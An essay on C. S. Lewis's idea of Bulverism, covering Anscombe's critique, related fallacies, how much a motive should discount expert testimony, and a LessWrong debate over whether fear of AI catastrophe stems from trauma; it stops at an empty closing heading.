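# Bulverism in AI risk debates: explaining opponents' motives instead of refuting them

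## What did C. S. Lewis mean by Bulverism?

Bulverism is the practice of assuming that a view is wrong, without showing that it is, and then explaining why someone holds it. C. S. Lewis, the Oxford literary scholar who wrote the Narnia books, invented the word in the 1940s for a habit he kept meeting in arguments about religion and politics. People on both sides of the current dispute over whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe do the same thing.

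An accelerationist, someone who wants AI developed faster and with fewer restrictions, might say of his opponents, "They expect AI to kill everyone because they are anxious people. If computers had never existed, they would be dreading something else." An AI doomer, an often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI may well destroy or disempower humanity, might answer, "He wants AI built faster and sees no danger because he has money in it." Each could be right about the other's psychology, but neither has offered an object-level argument, meaning one about what AI will do rather than about the people discussing it.

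Lewis's essay on Bulverism began as a magazine column. Smilde (2008), in *Quotations and Allusions in C. S. Lewis's shorter writings*, traces it to "Notes on the Way" in *Time and Tide* of 29 March 1941. Lewis revised it as a paper for the Oxford Socratic Club, a discussion society of which he was president, and read it there on 7 February 1944. *The Socratic Digest* published this longer version that June. Most people now read the essay in *God in the Dock*, a 1970 collection edited by Walter Hooper. The last pages there are notes that the club's secretary took while Lewis spoke, so part of the theological argument survives only at second hand.

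### The argument about tainted thoughts

Lewis's targets were Freudians and Marxists, or at least a caricature of them. If a hundred people think Elizabeth I was a great queen, his Freudian says they all have a mother-complex. If they think freedom is a good thing, his Marxist says they all belong to the bourgeoisie, which profits from laissez-faire. Both treat the thought as "tainted at the source". Lewis wants to ask anyone who argues this way whether all thoughts are tainted or only some, and whether the taint makes a thought untrue.

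If the critic replies that all thoughts are tainted and that the taint makes them untrue, then Freudianism and Marxism are untrue too, since they are also systems of thought. If he replies that all thoughts are tainted but can still be true, then Freudianism and Marxism may be true, but so may the views they criticize. The only position left is that some thoughts are tainted and others are not, which Lewis says every sane man has always believed. The critic then needs a way to tell which thoughts are tainted.

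He might try suspecting whatever beliefs happen to suit the believer. Lewis thinks this is useless, because some of the things a person would like to believe must in fact be true; no universe could contradict everybody's wishes at every moment. (His question about truth does leave room for a weaker charge, that the taint robs a belief of support without making it false. Philosophers call that a debunking argument.)

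Lewis then gives the example that people remember, in which a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking can't settle the matter by examining the man's state of mind and has to work through the sum. If the arithmetic is right, discussing his psychology is a waste of time. A concealed wish may explain a mistake, but only after the sum has been checked and found wrong. Lewis says the same goes for "all thinking and all systems of thought", which is a big step from an example that anyone can easily check.

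Lewis's rule is that you must show "that a man is wrong before you start explaining why". He allows psychological explanations of the error after that, but objects to people who skip the first step and distract the audience from the omission by explaining how the man became so silly.

Lewis says he had found this so common over fifteen years that he had to name it, and he named it after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together greater than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and the boy realizes at once that "refutation is no necessary part of argument". The father's claim is a theorem, so it would be true even if his wife were right about why he made it.

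Lewis uses his own religion to show that any side of a dispute can use Bulverism. Critics told him that comfortable parsons had every reason to promise nineteenth-century workers a reward in another world. Lewis grants this, but replies that modern people have every reason to persuade themselves that nothing eternal stands behind the morality they are rejecting. Both motives would exist whether or not Christianity were true, so neither helps settle whether it is. The same happens in politics, where capitalists are called bad economists because everyone knows why they want capitalism, and Communists are called bad economists because everyone knows why they want Communism. One or both doctrines may well be false, but only reasoning about economics can show that.

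Lewis adds that Bulverism defeats itself, since "You must reason even to Bulverize" and a proof that all proofs are invalid would itself be invalid. This argument works against someone who thinks every belief is tainted, but not against the more usual Bulverist, who thinks only his opponents' beliefs are. Lewis's replies to him are that one must show that a person is wrong before explaining why, and that his opponents can use the same tactic against him.

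### Causes, reasons and Anscombe's objection

In the second half of the essay, which people quote much less, Lewis turns to what must be true of the world for any reasoning to be trustworthy. He divides the sources of belief into causes and reasons. Causes are mindless events that can produce things other than beliefs; a blow to the head may produce a belief or only a bruise. Reasons come from axioms and inferences and affect only beliefs. The Bulverist tries to show that his opponent's beliefs have only causes and that his own have only reasons.

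Lewis then adopts the principle that a belief is worthless if causes can fully account for it. He applies this to our confidence in axioms and inferences, on which all other beliefs rest. If mindless events produced that confidence, he argues, we could know nothing. Since we do know things, he concludes that thought cannot be the product of such events. He rejects the reply that natural selection favored useful ways of thinking, because it infers truth from usefulness and so assumes the reliability of inference that it is meant to explain. Lewis then argues that since human reason is not a product of nature, and no one can seriously believe that he exists by his own power, human reason must derive from a self-existent Reason outside nature, which is God.

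Lewis put this argument at more length in the third chapter of his book *Miracles* (1947). Elizabeth Anscombe, a young Oxford philosopher, attacked that chapter at the Socratic Club on 2 February 1948. As a Catholic, she did not dispute the conclusion that God exists. Smilde (2011) reconstructs the exchange in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*. Lewis had written that no thought is valid if irrational causes can fully explain it. Anscombe replied that he was confusing irrational causes with merely non-rational ones. Wishful thinking is an irrational cause of belief, while the firing of neurons is a non-rational cause, since there is nothing unreasonable about it. She argued that even if all our beliefs have non-rational causes, that gives us no reason to doubt them. We have reason to doubt a belief only when we know that it had a particular cause notorious for producing unreasonable beliefs.

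She also questioned his use of the word "because". It can introduce a man's grounds for a belief, as in "He believes it because the premises entail it", or the belief's causal history, as in "He believes it because certain things happened in his brain". Both explanations can be true at once, and a complete causal history does not cancel the grounds. If a man has good reasons and they are really his reasons, he is thinking rationally, whatever caused him to do so.

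Lewis conceded part of this. In a note published with her paper, he admitted that "valid" had been a bad word for what he meant, and that the relation of cause to effect differs from that of ground to consequent. But he thought the distinction made his difficulty sharper, because thinking a conclusion is an event that earlier events must bring about, which makes it hard to see what the logical grounds contribute. For the 1960 edition he replaced ten paragraphs of the chapter with twenty-five new ones and removed the word "irrational" entirely. Anscombe wrote in 1981 that the new version was a real improvement, though she still found much to criticize. A passage on the blog Dangerous Idea (2017) reports that she examined the revised argument in detail and found it full of confusions and false assertions. Biographers often describe the 1948 evening as a plain defeat for Lewis. Smilde thinks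 that neither won and both gained, and mentions reports that each afterwards said "I won".

Lewis's rule is that you must show that someone is wrong before you explain why they made the mistake. His bank balance example of this rule needs only the premise that arithmetic, not the psychology of the person adding up, decides whether a sum is correct. An atheist can accept that premise as easily as Lewis could.

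Anscombe's objection supports Lewis's rule better than his own theory does. If a belief is worthless whenever causes fully account for it, a Bulverist could discredit it with a complete enough explanation of how someone's childhood or salary produced it. The belief would not count as knowledge, even if it happened to be true, and nobody would have to look at the arguments. On Anscombe's view, no such explanation is enough by itself, because the person might also have good reasons, and the way to find out is to examine them. Her view also leaves room to ask whether fear and money are among the causes notorious for producing bad beliefs, a question Lewis's rule seems to exclude.

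### Bulverism and its neighbors

Bulverism is close to ad hominem and to two other textbook fallacies. One reader who commented on *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), a post by the Lewis scholar Brenton Dickieson on his blog A Pilgrim in Narnia, thought it sounded like plain ad hominem. The differences are easiest to see by making minimal changes to one sentence about an imaginary AI safety researcher.

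| Fallacy | The sentence |
|---|---|
| Bulverism | "She thinks AI will escape human control because she is an anxious person." |
| Genetic fallacy | "Her belief that AI will escape human control comes from anxiety, so it is false." |
| Circumstantial ad hominem | "She is paid to think AI will escape human control, so her argument for it is no good." |
| Poisoning the well | "Before she tells you that AI will escape human control, you should know how anxious she is." |

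The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false only by where it came from. McGraw Hill's glossary of fallacies mentions only rejecting claims, while IU Pressbooks' *Arguments X* also covers accepting a claim because of its origin. In the table, the word "so" marks the fallacy, because the speaker infers from the belief's origin that it is false. A Bulverist instead assumes the belief is false and goes straight to explaining why someone holds it.

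Circumstantial ad hominem means rejecting an argument because of the arguer's interests or situation. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* reports the usual textbook account, in which the speaker alleges that the opponent's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. Much Bulverism would fit that description. But a circumstantial ad hominem replies to an argument and gives a reason, however poor, for rejecting it. A Bulverist can also explain away the views of people who have not argued for anything, and the cause he names need not be an interest; Bulver's mother attributed her husband's view simply to his being a man.

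Poisoning the well means trying to discredit someone before they speak, so that the audience will discount whatever they say.

The Bulverist sentence in the table looks the most innocent of the four, since it could be a simple report about somebody's temperament. It becomes an argument only with the parts that the speaker leaves unsaid:

1. AI will not escape human control.
2. Her belief that it will is therefore a mistake, and something must explain the mistake.
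3. Her anxiety explains it.
4. So nobody needs to take seriously the idea that AI will escape human control.

The argument is circular because the dismissal in the last line depends on the assumption in the first, which is what she disputes. Without that assumption, the remark about anxiety shows only that an anxious person believes AI will escape human control, which could be true even if AI does escape. The remark is not circular on its own, since it is a claim about a person and there could be good evidence for it. The whole sequence would not be circular either if the speaker had already given independent grounds for the first line.

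### The rule on Arbital

Dickieson thought in 2017 that the word had never caught on, though he saw the habit everywhere. By then, some writing about AI already used the word. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued since the 2000s that superhuman AI could be catastrophic, helped found Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend). Yudkowsky (2016) defines the term in *Bulverism* as explaining what goes wrong in people's minds when they hold a belief before explaining why the belief is wrong. He bans the practice from the site. Critics often call Yudkowsky a doomer, so the rule protects him, but it also applies to what he writes about them.

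He also classes Bulverism as a type of poisoning the well. This description fits a writer who discusses his opponents' neuroses before their arguments, or never gets to the arguments. It fits Bulver's mother less well, because she responded after her husband had made his claim.

A companion page on Arbital covers psychologizing, which means speculating about what in people's minds leads them to a mistaken view. Psychologizing becomes Bulverism when the writer has not first refuted the view. Arbital allows psychologizing on the grounds that cognitive biases are real and people sometimes err for systematic reasons. But it considers the practice dangerous and quick to degenerate, and asks writers to label every instance.

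The page's example is belief in UFOs. A writer who wants to discuss what goes wrong in believers' minds should begin by linking to a page that argues there are no UFOs. He should say that he thinks this page establishes the point, and send readers who don't know the arguments there first. He may then announce that he will psychologize about why people believe in UFOs anyway. This is a clumsy way to begin, as Arbital acknowledges. The page says that if labeling the psychologizing makes a page "less snappy, persuasive, and fun to read", that is "an intended effect of this rule". The reason given is that psychologizing is fun and, if unchecked, would crowd out the duller work of arguing about the subject.

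Lewis wanted writers to show their opponent's error, but the Arbital rule only requires them to think someone has shown it and to say where. A link to a weak refutation would satisfy the rule, though a reader who disagrees would at least know which page to dispute.

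## When is a person's motive evidence about a claim?

Lewis's bank balance is an easy case because anyone who has the figures can redo the sum. Many claims about AI are harder to check. If a company reports that its unreleased model failed every test of its ability to plan a cyberattack, outsiders can't repeat the tests without the model. Nobody can yet check an expert's forecast of the next ten years. Both the report and the forecast are testimony, meaning claims that a hearer accepts on the speaker's word because he can't check them himself.

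Suppose the chief scientist of an AI company, who owns a lot of its shares, argues that a new model can't escape human control because escaping takes abilities it lacks. She reports that her team tested it for those abilities and found none. She then asks the government to let her company decide when to release the model. Each time, a critic answers that she stands to make a fortune.

The answer is irrelevant to her argument, because a scientist with no shares could make the same argument and it would be just as good. The answer gives some reason to doubt her report, because outsiders have only her word for what the tests found. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* similarly says that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but a liar can still give a valid argument. The answer is directly relevant to her request, because she wants the power to make a decision in which her interests and the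 public's may conflict. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties should step aside for the same reason, even if nobody expects a bad ruling.

Arguments often rely on testimony. For example, a scientist might argue from the premise that a model lacks certain abilities, with only her own report to support it. A critic can accept her reasoning and still doubt that premise.

Knowing a source's motive may also help people decide what to read. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, points out that no one could finish checking every statement they hear, and that judging a source to be biased lets them move on quickly. That may be a sensible way to save time, but it doesn't show whether the skipped argument is sound.

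### How far to discount an interested expert

An example shows how a motive affects the value of testimony as evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 AI systems are dangerous and the rest are safe. Nobody can tell them apart by looking, so a hearer who picks one at random should think it has a 20% chance of being dangerous. He then asks an expert who has examined it whether it is dangerous.

The first expert has no stake in the answer. He says "safe" with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.2 if it is dangerous. He would therefore call 64 of the 80 safe systems in the collection safe, along with 4 of the 20 dangerous ones. Of the 68 systems he calls safe, 4 are dangerous, so his saying "safe" lowers the estimated risk from 20% to about 6%.

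The second expert works for the manufacturer, which pays him to say "safe". He says it with probability 0.95 if the system is safe and 0.85 if it is dangerous. Out of 80 safe systems and 20 dangerous ones, he would call 76 of the safe ones and 17 of the dangerous ones safe. His reassurance therefore lowers the probability of danger only slightly, from 20% to about 18% (17 out of 93).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely someone is to make a statement if it is true than if it is false.

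| Statement | Probability if the system is safe | Probability if it is dangerous | Likelihood ratio | Risk after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert: "safe" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 6% |
| Disinterested expert: "dangerous" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 | 50% |
| Paid expert: "safe" | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.1 | 18% |
| Paid expert: "dangerous" | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 | 43% |

The paid expert's motive makes his assurance very weak evidence, but the assurance should still slightly lower the hearer's estimate of the risk. It is therefore a mistake to reason, "He's paid to say it's safe, so it must be dangerous." The assurance would be evidence of danger only if the expert said "safe" more often about dangerous systems than about safe ones. That could happen if the manufacturer hired outside experts only when its own engineers were worried, but the hearer would need evidence of this beyond the expert's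 fee.

Adding more paid experts doesn't help much. On these numbers it would take 13 of them, all saying "safe" and each judging independently, to outweigh one disinterested colleague. Experts who share an employer or who formed their opinions by deferring to one another are unlikely to judge independently.

When the paid expert says "dangerous", he is speaking against his interest, and the risk rises to 43%, almost as high as if the disinterested expert had said it. His pay can't explain the warning, because it gives him a reason to say "safe" whatever he finds. His warning could even be stronger evidence than the disinterested expert's. If he said "dangerous" about only 1% of safe systems instead of 5%, the risk after his warning would be 79%.

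A statement against interest is only as reliable as the speaker's knowledge of the subject. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control although it costs her campaign contributions. People might admire her courage, but it would be a fallacy to infer that her position is correct. Her sacrifice is evidence that she is sincere. The paid expert's warning carries more weight because he has examined the system, while she may know no more about gun control than her voters do.

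### Do interests predict what people report?

The numbers in the paid expert example were made up, and a real discount needs evidence about how much interests distort reports. Medicine has a lot of this evidence because many trials with different funders address similar questions. The most thorough survey is Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), in which Lundh and four colleagues pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

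Sponsored studies found the sponsor's product effective 1.27 times as often as other studies did (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and reached favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. The sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding (keeping people in a trial from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did.

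These comparisons don't rule out the innocent explanation that companies fund trials of better drugs. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by examining psychiatric trials that compared exactly the same drugs but had different funders. A drug still looked substantially more effective when its manufacturer had funded the trial. In an example from her data reported by ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Effexor's maker funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. With only three trials in the second group, the example illustrates her finding but is weak evidence for it.

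Oostrom found that publication bias, the tendency for unwelcome results to stay unpublished, was an important part of the explanation. She suggests that pre-registration, in which researchers publicly commit to a trial before they run it, may overcome the problem. Interested parties can also mislead people in their testimony by leaving out unwelcome facts, without saying anything false. For example, if the chief scientist's team ran fifty tests, she could give a true account of the forty that went well and not mention the other ten.

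Studies of drinks and health show a similar pattern. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of research on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry reported an unfavorable outcome, while 7 of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding did.

But interests don't always have the expected effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that experiments without industry money gave higher estimates of how well these cholesterol drugs work in animals. Favorable conclusions were still more common among the sponsored experiments (18 of 19, against 21 of 28), though that difference could be due to chance.

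So interests predict results, at least in medicine, and it is reasonable to ask who paid. But the figure of 1.27 compares sponsored studies with unsponsored ones, so it is not a likelihood ratio, which would require knowing how often a sponsor would report success if the drug didn't work. The figure also doesn't transfer directly to AI companies, whose tests are much less uniform than drug trials. It suggests, though, that "they were paid, so ignore them" is too strong a rule even for drug companies.

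### Do audiences react to the charge?

Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, measured how much accusations against scientists change people's attitudes to the scientists' claims. They gave 439 American college students scientific claims that were either invented or obscure, so that few would already have a view. In one claim, a Dr. Martinez says that a chemical in a brand of foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some students read only the claim. Others also read one critical sentence, for example that his research had no control group, that he had fabricated data, that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for over eight years, or that colleagues thought him sloppy. All the students rated their attitude to the claim on a six-point scale.

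Flaws in the research, such as a missing control group, lowered the average rating by 0.63 points. Conflicts of interest lowered it by 0.59 points, a statistically indistinguishable amount. When Barnes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 199 adults from across the United States, research flaws lowered the rating by 0.57 points and conflicts of interest by 0.83, and the difference was again not statistically significant. Calling the scientist sloppy, or saying that his degree came from a university with low standards, had no detectable effect in either experiment.

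Barnes and colleagues say they tested what does influence people, not what should. The readers were right to give some weight to the consultancy, since they had only Dr. Martinez's word for the claim. But they ignored sloppiness, which should also weaken a scientist's testimony. They also reacted to a possible motive for error about as strongly as to an actual error in the research. This may be part of Bulverism's appeal, since finding out who pays someone is usually much easier than finding a flaw in their evidence.

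### Debunking arguments

A motive can also feature in a debunking argument, which goes like this:

1. A certain cause produced the belief.
2. That cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The believer has no independent reasons for it.
4. So the belief is unsupported.

Klement describes another politician, who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that her constituents would not elect her otherwise. She would have taken this position whether or not the policy was any good, so her support is not evidence for or against it. Somebody else may still have excellent arguments for the policy.

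The conclusion is "unsupported" rather than "false" because an unreliable method can still produce true beliefs. Klement's example is a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random. Someone who trusts it has no justification for his beliefs, but about half of them will be true. To infer that a belief is false, one would need to know that it came from a method Klement calls anti-reliable, which produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. He thinks such methods are rare, though he allows that teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything might be using one.

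All three premises can fail. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, holds that such arguments generally have a simple and valid form, but that their soundness depends on the particular causal story. The first premise states that story, but as Klement notes, the causes of most of our beliefs are opaque even to us. A critic who has never met the believer is often guessing at those causes.

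Showing that a belief has a cause is not enough to establish the second premise. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) describes believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it, since he probably wouldn't remember that name if the baby were a girl. Telling him "You just believe that because you remember the name" would be accurate, but it wouldn't give him a reason to doubt the belief.

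The third premise causes the most trouble in disputes where people have published their arguments. To say that someone has no independent reasons, a critic has to examine the reasons she gives and show that they fail. This is nearly what Lewis's rule requires, but slightly easier, because the critic only has to show that her reasons are bad, not that her conclusion is wrong.

Klement describes one situation in which a rival explanation is enough by itself, which is when someone argues that the truth of a claim best explains why so many people believe it. If someone says, "So many AI researchers are worried that there must be something to worry about," a critic may reply that worry spreads easily among colleagues. If someone says, "Companies wouldn't invest this much if the danger were real," a critic may reply that investors copy one another. Neither critic is guilty of Bulverism, because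 the original argument already depended on why other people hold their beliefs. A successful reply defeats that argument but doesn't affect the other evidence for or against the claim.

### The case against talking about bias

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), on his blog Slate Star Codex, that people should hardly ever bring up their opponents' biases. His first reason is that everyone has biases in every direction. A liberal could dismiss him as a well-off straight white man, and a conservative could dismiss him as an atheist Jewish psychiatrist from the San Francisco Bay Area. A critic who runs out of real biases to cite can also invent one, such as "hidebound Luddite-ism", which may just be a rude name for disagreeing with the critic about technology.

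People are also bad at judging which biases matter. Alexander cites an experiment in which partisans watched a video about Israel and Palestine that was meant to be neutral, and each side thought it favored the other.

The person with the most at stake may also know the most. Alexander imagines King Edward and a Jew debating whether to expel all the Jews from England. The Jew has far more to lose, but it would be perverse to discount what he says for that reason. Alexander sees no clear principle for when to trust the more affected person less and when to trust him more, and he expects people to pick whichever suits their side.

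Finally, he thinks that accusations of bias are unproductive. A man who is told that he believes something because of his upbringing can reconsider the belief and find that it still seems right, and then there is nothing more he can do. The accusation also makes it harder for him to change his mind, since he can't do so without seeming to admit that he was biased. And if the accuser has better evidence, he could have presented that instead.

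These objections are good when there is an argument to discuss. They are weaker against testimony, because a hearer who can't check a claim has no argument to assess and must still decide how far to believe the speaker. Alexander's exceptions allow for this. He thinks it is fair to mention a bias that would surprise people, such as when a drug company ran the study that vindicates its drug. He also thinks it is fair when someone can measure the bias or when a less biased source is available.

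Likelihood ratios help with his other worries. Everyone has some motive, but some motives affect what a person says more than others. A childhood spent watching science fiction probably changes an engineer's statements about safety less than a bonus that depends on the launch date. Likelihood ratios also let us weigh a speaker's knowledge and interest together. The engineer who ran the tests knows more than any outsider, which makes her statements more informative, but she also has more to lose, which makes her reassurances, though not her warnings, less informative. The king's case is different because he and the Jew are debating what to do, and the harm to the people he would expel is itself a reason not to expel them.

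The hearer still has to establish that the bias exists. Ballantyne borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. At a high-school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel, and the man next to you thinks the opposite. You then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion, since parents tend to misjudge their own children's playing. But if he is also a professional contest judge trained to avoid favoring his own students, that training may counteract the bias. On Ballantyne's account, you need reason to think that a factor tends to bias this sort of judgment and that it applies to this person, and you must know of nothing that counteracts it. Many accusations of bias address only the first of these conditions.

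Ballantyne doubts that people can judge well when to discount an opponent's view as biased, because they see bias in others much more readily than in themselves. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. People judge others by their behavior but judge themselves by introspection, which mostly doesn't reveal bias. He compares them to a pilot who knows that thin air can impair her reasoning without her noticing. Her fuel calculation will seem fine to her whether or not she is impaired, so she needs an oxygen detector rather than another look at the calculation. He concludes that people who know about the blind spot have good reason to discount their opponents less often than they would like, and so to be less sure of their own views.

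Alexander thinks bias arguments are best used on oneself. A person knows more about his own history than a stranger on the internet, is less likely to invent biases to accuse himself of, and can try to correct the ones he finds. Alexander suspects he is biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads communist books and looks for good communist arguments. An AI researcher could ask what money, friends or reputation she would lose if she changed her mind about the danger, and then read the people she would least like to agree with. If she has already examined a hundred of their arguments and found them all bad, she may be right to expect little of the next one, even though her attitude would look just like prejudice to a stranger.

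### When the charge of Bulverism succeeds

Catching someone in Bulverism doesn't show that his target is right. If a critic says that a researcher fears AI only because she is anxious, she can point out that he hasn't refuted her claim. That answers his remark, but it doesn't change the probability that AI is dangerous. To conclude that she must be right would be an argument from fallacy, which means inferring that a conclusion is false because someone has argued for it badly.

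She could also go wrong by adding that her critic talks about her anxiety only because he has no arguments. She would be explaining his motive before checking whether he has any arguments.

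## Is it Bulverism to call AI doomers anxious, traumatised or a cult?

People have diagnosed real believers in AI catastrophe in much the same way as the imaginary anxious researcher in the earlier examples. The best documented diagnosis comes from their own community on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that Yudkowsky founded. Many of its members think AI could kill everyone. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on the forum, Valentine (2025) suggested that early trauma may be behind much of the alarm. Commenters accused him of something close to Bulverism, and he replied.

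### Valentine's trauma model

Valentine asks readers to suppose that many very smart people suffered something painful before they could speak, such as a mother who wouldn't hold them. They had no concept yet of a mother, or even of an object, so the pain shaped their whole sense of what the world is like. An infant in pain cries so that somebody will hold it. The adult still has this drive, but his only way of crying is to describe the world as horrifying and try to convince others. When they agree, he feels heard but not comforted, so he has to cry louder.

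A community of such people would talk one another into ever greater alarm. Valentine compares this to a Shepard tone, an audio illusion in which a looping sound seems to rise in pitch forever. He adds that the pain can become attached to a real problem, and the sufferer can then dismiss any talk of his feelings because the problem is real.

Valentine concedes that there is a real concern about AI and some sound logic behind it. His best guess is that the community exaggerates the danger but hasn't made it up. He isn't sure that trauma is the cause, and says readers who are confident in their view of AI could sensibly ignore the idea as a hard-to-falsify distraction.

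### The charge of Bulverism

One commenter agreed with some of the post but found the trauma part "too much like Bulverism for my taste". Valentine replied that he didn't want to treat his opponents as automatically wrong. He hoped both sides could name signs that would show whether he was right, and then check for them.

Another commenter, who had also looked it up, put the charge in logical form:

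1. A group makes argument X.
2. A critic assumes that the group must be wrong because of some characteristic Y.
3. The critic concludes that X is flawed.

When a critic attributes the argument that doom is plausible to trauma, fear or fixation, and concludes from this that the argument is wrong, the charge is closer to the genetic fallacy than to Bulverism. A Bulverist assumes the error instead of inferring it from the motive.

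Valentine assumes that the alarm about AI is out of proportion to the danger, though he doesn't assume that AI is safe. His evidence is mostly about the people who are alarmed: their desperate tone, their taste in the 2010s for discussing infinite torture at parties, and earlier generations' false alarms about the end of the world. This evidence can't show that they exaggerate without an estimate of the danger itself. Someone who puts the risk at 90% is exaggerating only if the real risk is lower, however desperate they sound. So Valentine Bulverizes, though tentatively, about the size of the danger but not about whether it exists.

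The commenter who set out the logical form added that people outside LessWrong also predict catastrophe, and that it is hard to see how their argument could become wrong because a traumatized group takes it up. Another commenter wrote, more bluntly, that whether Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other well-known researchers were "held as a baby" does not affect whether it is dangerous to build a superintelligence without reliable ways to shape its behavior.

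Another reader asked Valentine whether he would still suspect trauma if the people behind a failed forecast had no connection to the community. Valentine thought he would, but said he was paying more attention to why frightening predictions spread. The reader then imagined a forecaster, Jane McKindaNormal, who has never heard of LessWrong. Trauma among LessWrong's members might explain why they repeat Jane's forecast, but not why she made it. Valentine's model is easier to defend as an explanation of why forecasts spread, but it has no bearing on whether Jane is right.

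The commenter's other point was that Valentine's model adds to the usual fallacy the conclusion that the group's trauma leaves them unable to judge X for themselves. He thought this came close to gaslighting, even if Valentine meant well. Valentine does write that compelling arguments for doom don't help in deciding whether fear is distorting people's judgment, because frightened people would find them compelling anyway. But people who aren't frightened can check those arguments. Another commenter noted that if fear did make some arguments untrustworthy, people would have to fall back on whatever probability of disaster they had without them, which need not be low.

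Valentine's approach was more reasonable in one exchange. A commenter who works with language models wrote that a single breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). He refused to name the breakthrough, in case he helped someone build it. Valentine replied that he couldn't tell an honest report from an idea that was spreading because people are fixated on doom, so he would mostly ignore it. Since the commenter offered only testimony, with no argument to examine, it was reasonable for Valentine to ask what else might lead someone to make the claim.

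### Could January 2028 settle it?

Valentine proposed that LessWrong pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025. He chose 2028 partly because *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), depicts AI reaching superintelligence during 2027.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that most forecasters never expected a crisis so soon. Among people he knew with fairly short timelines, the most common prediction was about 2032 to 2037, and he thought the 2028 deadline made no sense given roughly 80% of registered predictions. Even Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was only their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Valentine accepted the objection; he had thought people were making predictions that events could soon prove wrong.

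A more basic problem is that a quiet 2028 in which people are as alarmed as ever would be only weak evidence that trauma drives the alarm. That outcome might be 90% likely if the trauma model is right and 80% likely if the danger is real and due in the 2030s. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which is as weak as the evidence from the paid expert's assurance that a system is safe. A disaster in 2027 wouldn't refute the trauma model either, since, as Valentine himself says, a person can have a panic attack in a building that really is on fire.

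The test also can't distinguish trauma from other psychological explanations, because they too would predict continued alarm if 2028 passes quietly. One commenter thought that people with unusual beliefs are lonely and that worrying together gives them a community. Another, Nate Showell, suggested that the end of the world is a good excuse for ignoring overdue bills and dirty dishes.

Since then the forecasts have moved in both directions. In the 2025 thread, one of the scenario's authors said that his timeline had lengthened by about a year over the previous twelve months. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo's median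 date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought by November that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. They based this on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate.

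These milestones differ, so they don't form a single trend. Valentine guessed that by 2028 people would be saying that timelines were a little longer than they once thought but AGI was just around the corner. But the forecasters now expect it sooner, and they have published their reasons. If they are even roughly right, January 2028 won't feel like mid-2025 and Valentine's condition for a pause won't be met. That still wouldn't show whether anyone's fear of AI comes from their childhood.

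Commenters suggested better tests that could be run right away. One commenter proposed comparing how much attention topics get with how useful they are. He thought that guessing the date of AGI was gripping but not very important strategically, while working out what happens inside AI models was important but less emotional. By this test, people who spend all their time on dates fit Valentine's model better than people who do the technical work. His impression was that the model was right about a distinct group, probably the majority, and wrong about the rest. The two sides would have to agree on what is useful before they could use this test.

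Another commenter proposed measuring mood, with a standard questionnaire called PANAS or with heart rate, to see whether people feel worse once they become convinced of the danger. A simple correlation between anxiety and belief wouldn't show much, because believing that everyone may soon die could make a calm person anxious. The commenter's own concern was that people who focus on AI risk may spend less time on things like exercise and meditation, and feel worse for that reason. He also suggested checking whether believers who take up one of these activities feel better and become less convinced. If they did, mood would be affecting belief, but this wouldn't show whether anxious or calm people judge AI more accurately.

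So far there is only anecdotal evidence on whether anxiety or trauma makes people worry about AI. One commenter had a lifelong anxiety disorder but wasn't very worried about AI. Another considered himself more traumatized than most people on LessWrong, yet expected AGI much later than they did. Valentine replied that most forms of trauma don't turn people into alcoholics either.

### Advice about fear and verdicts on belief

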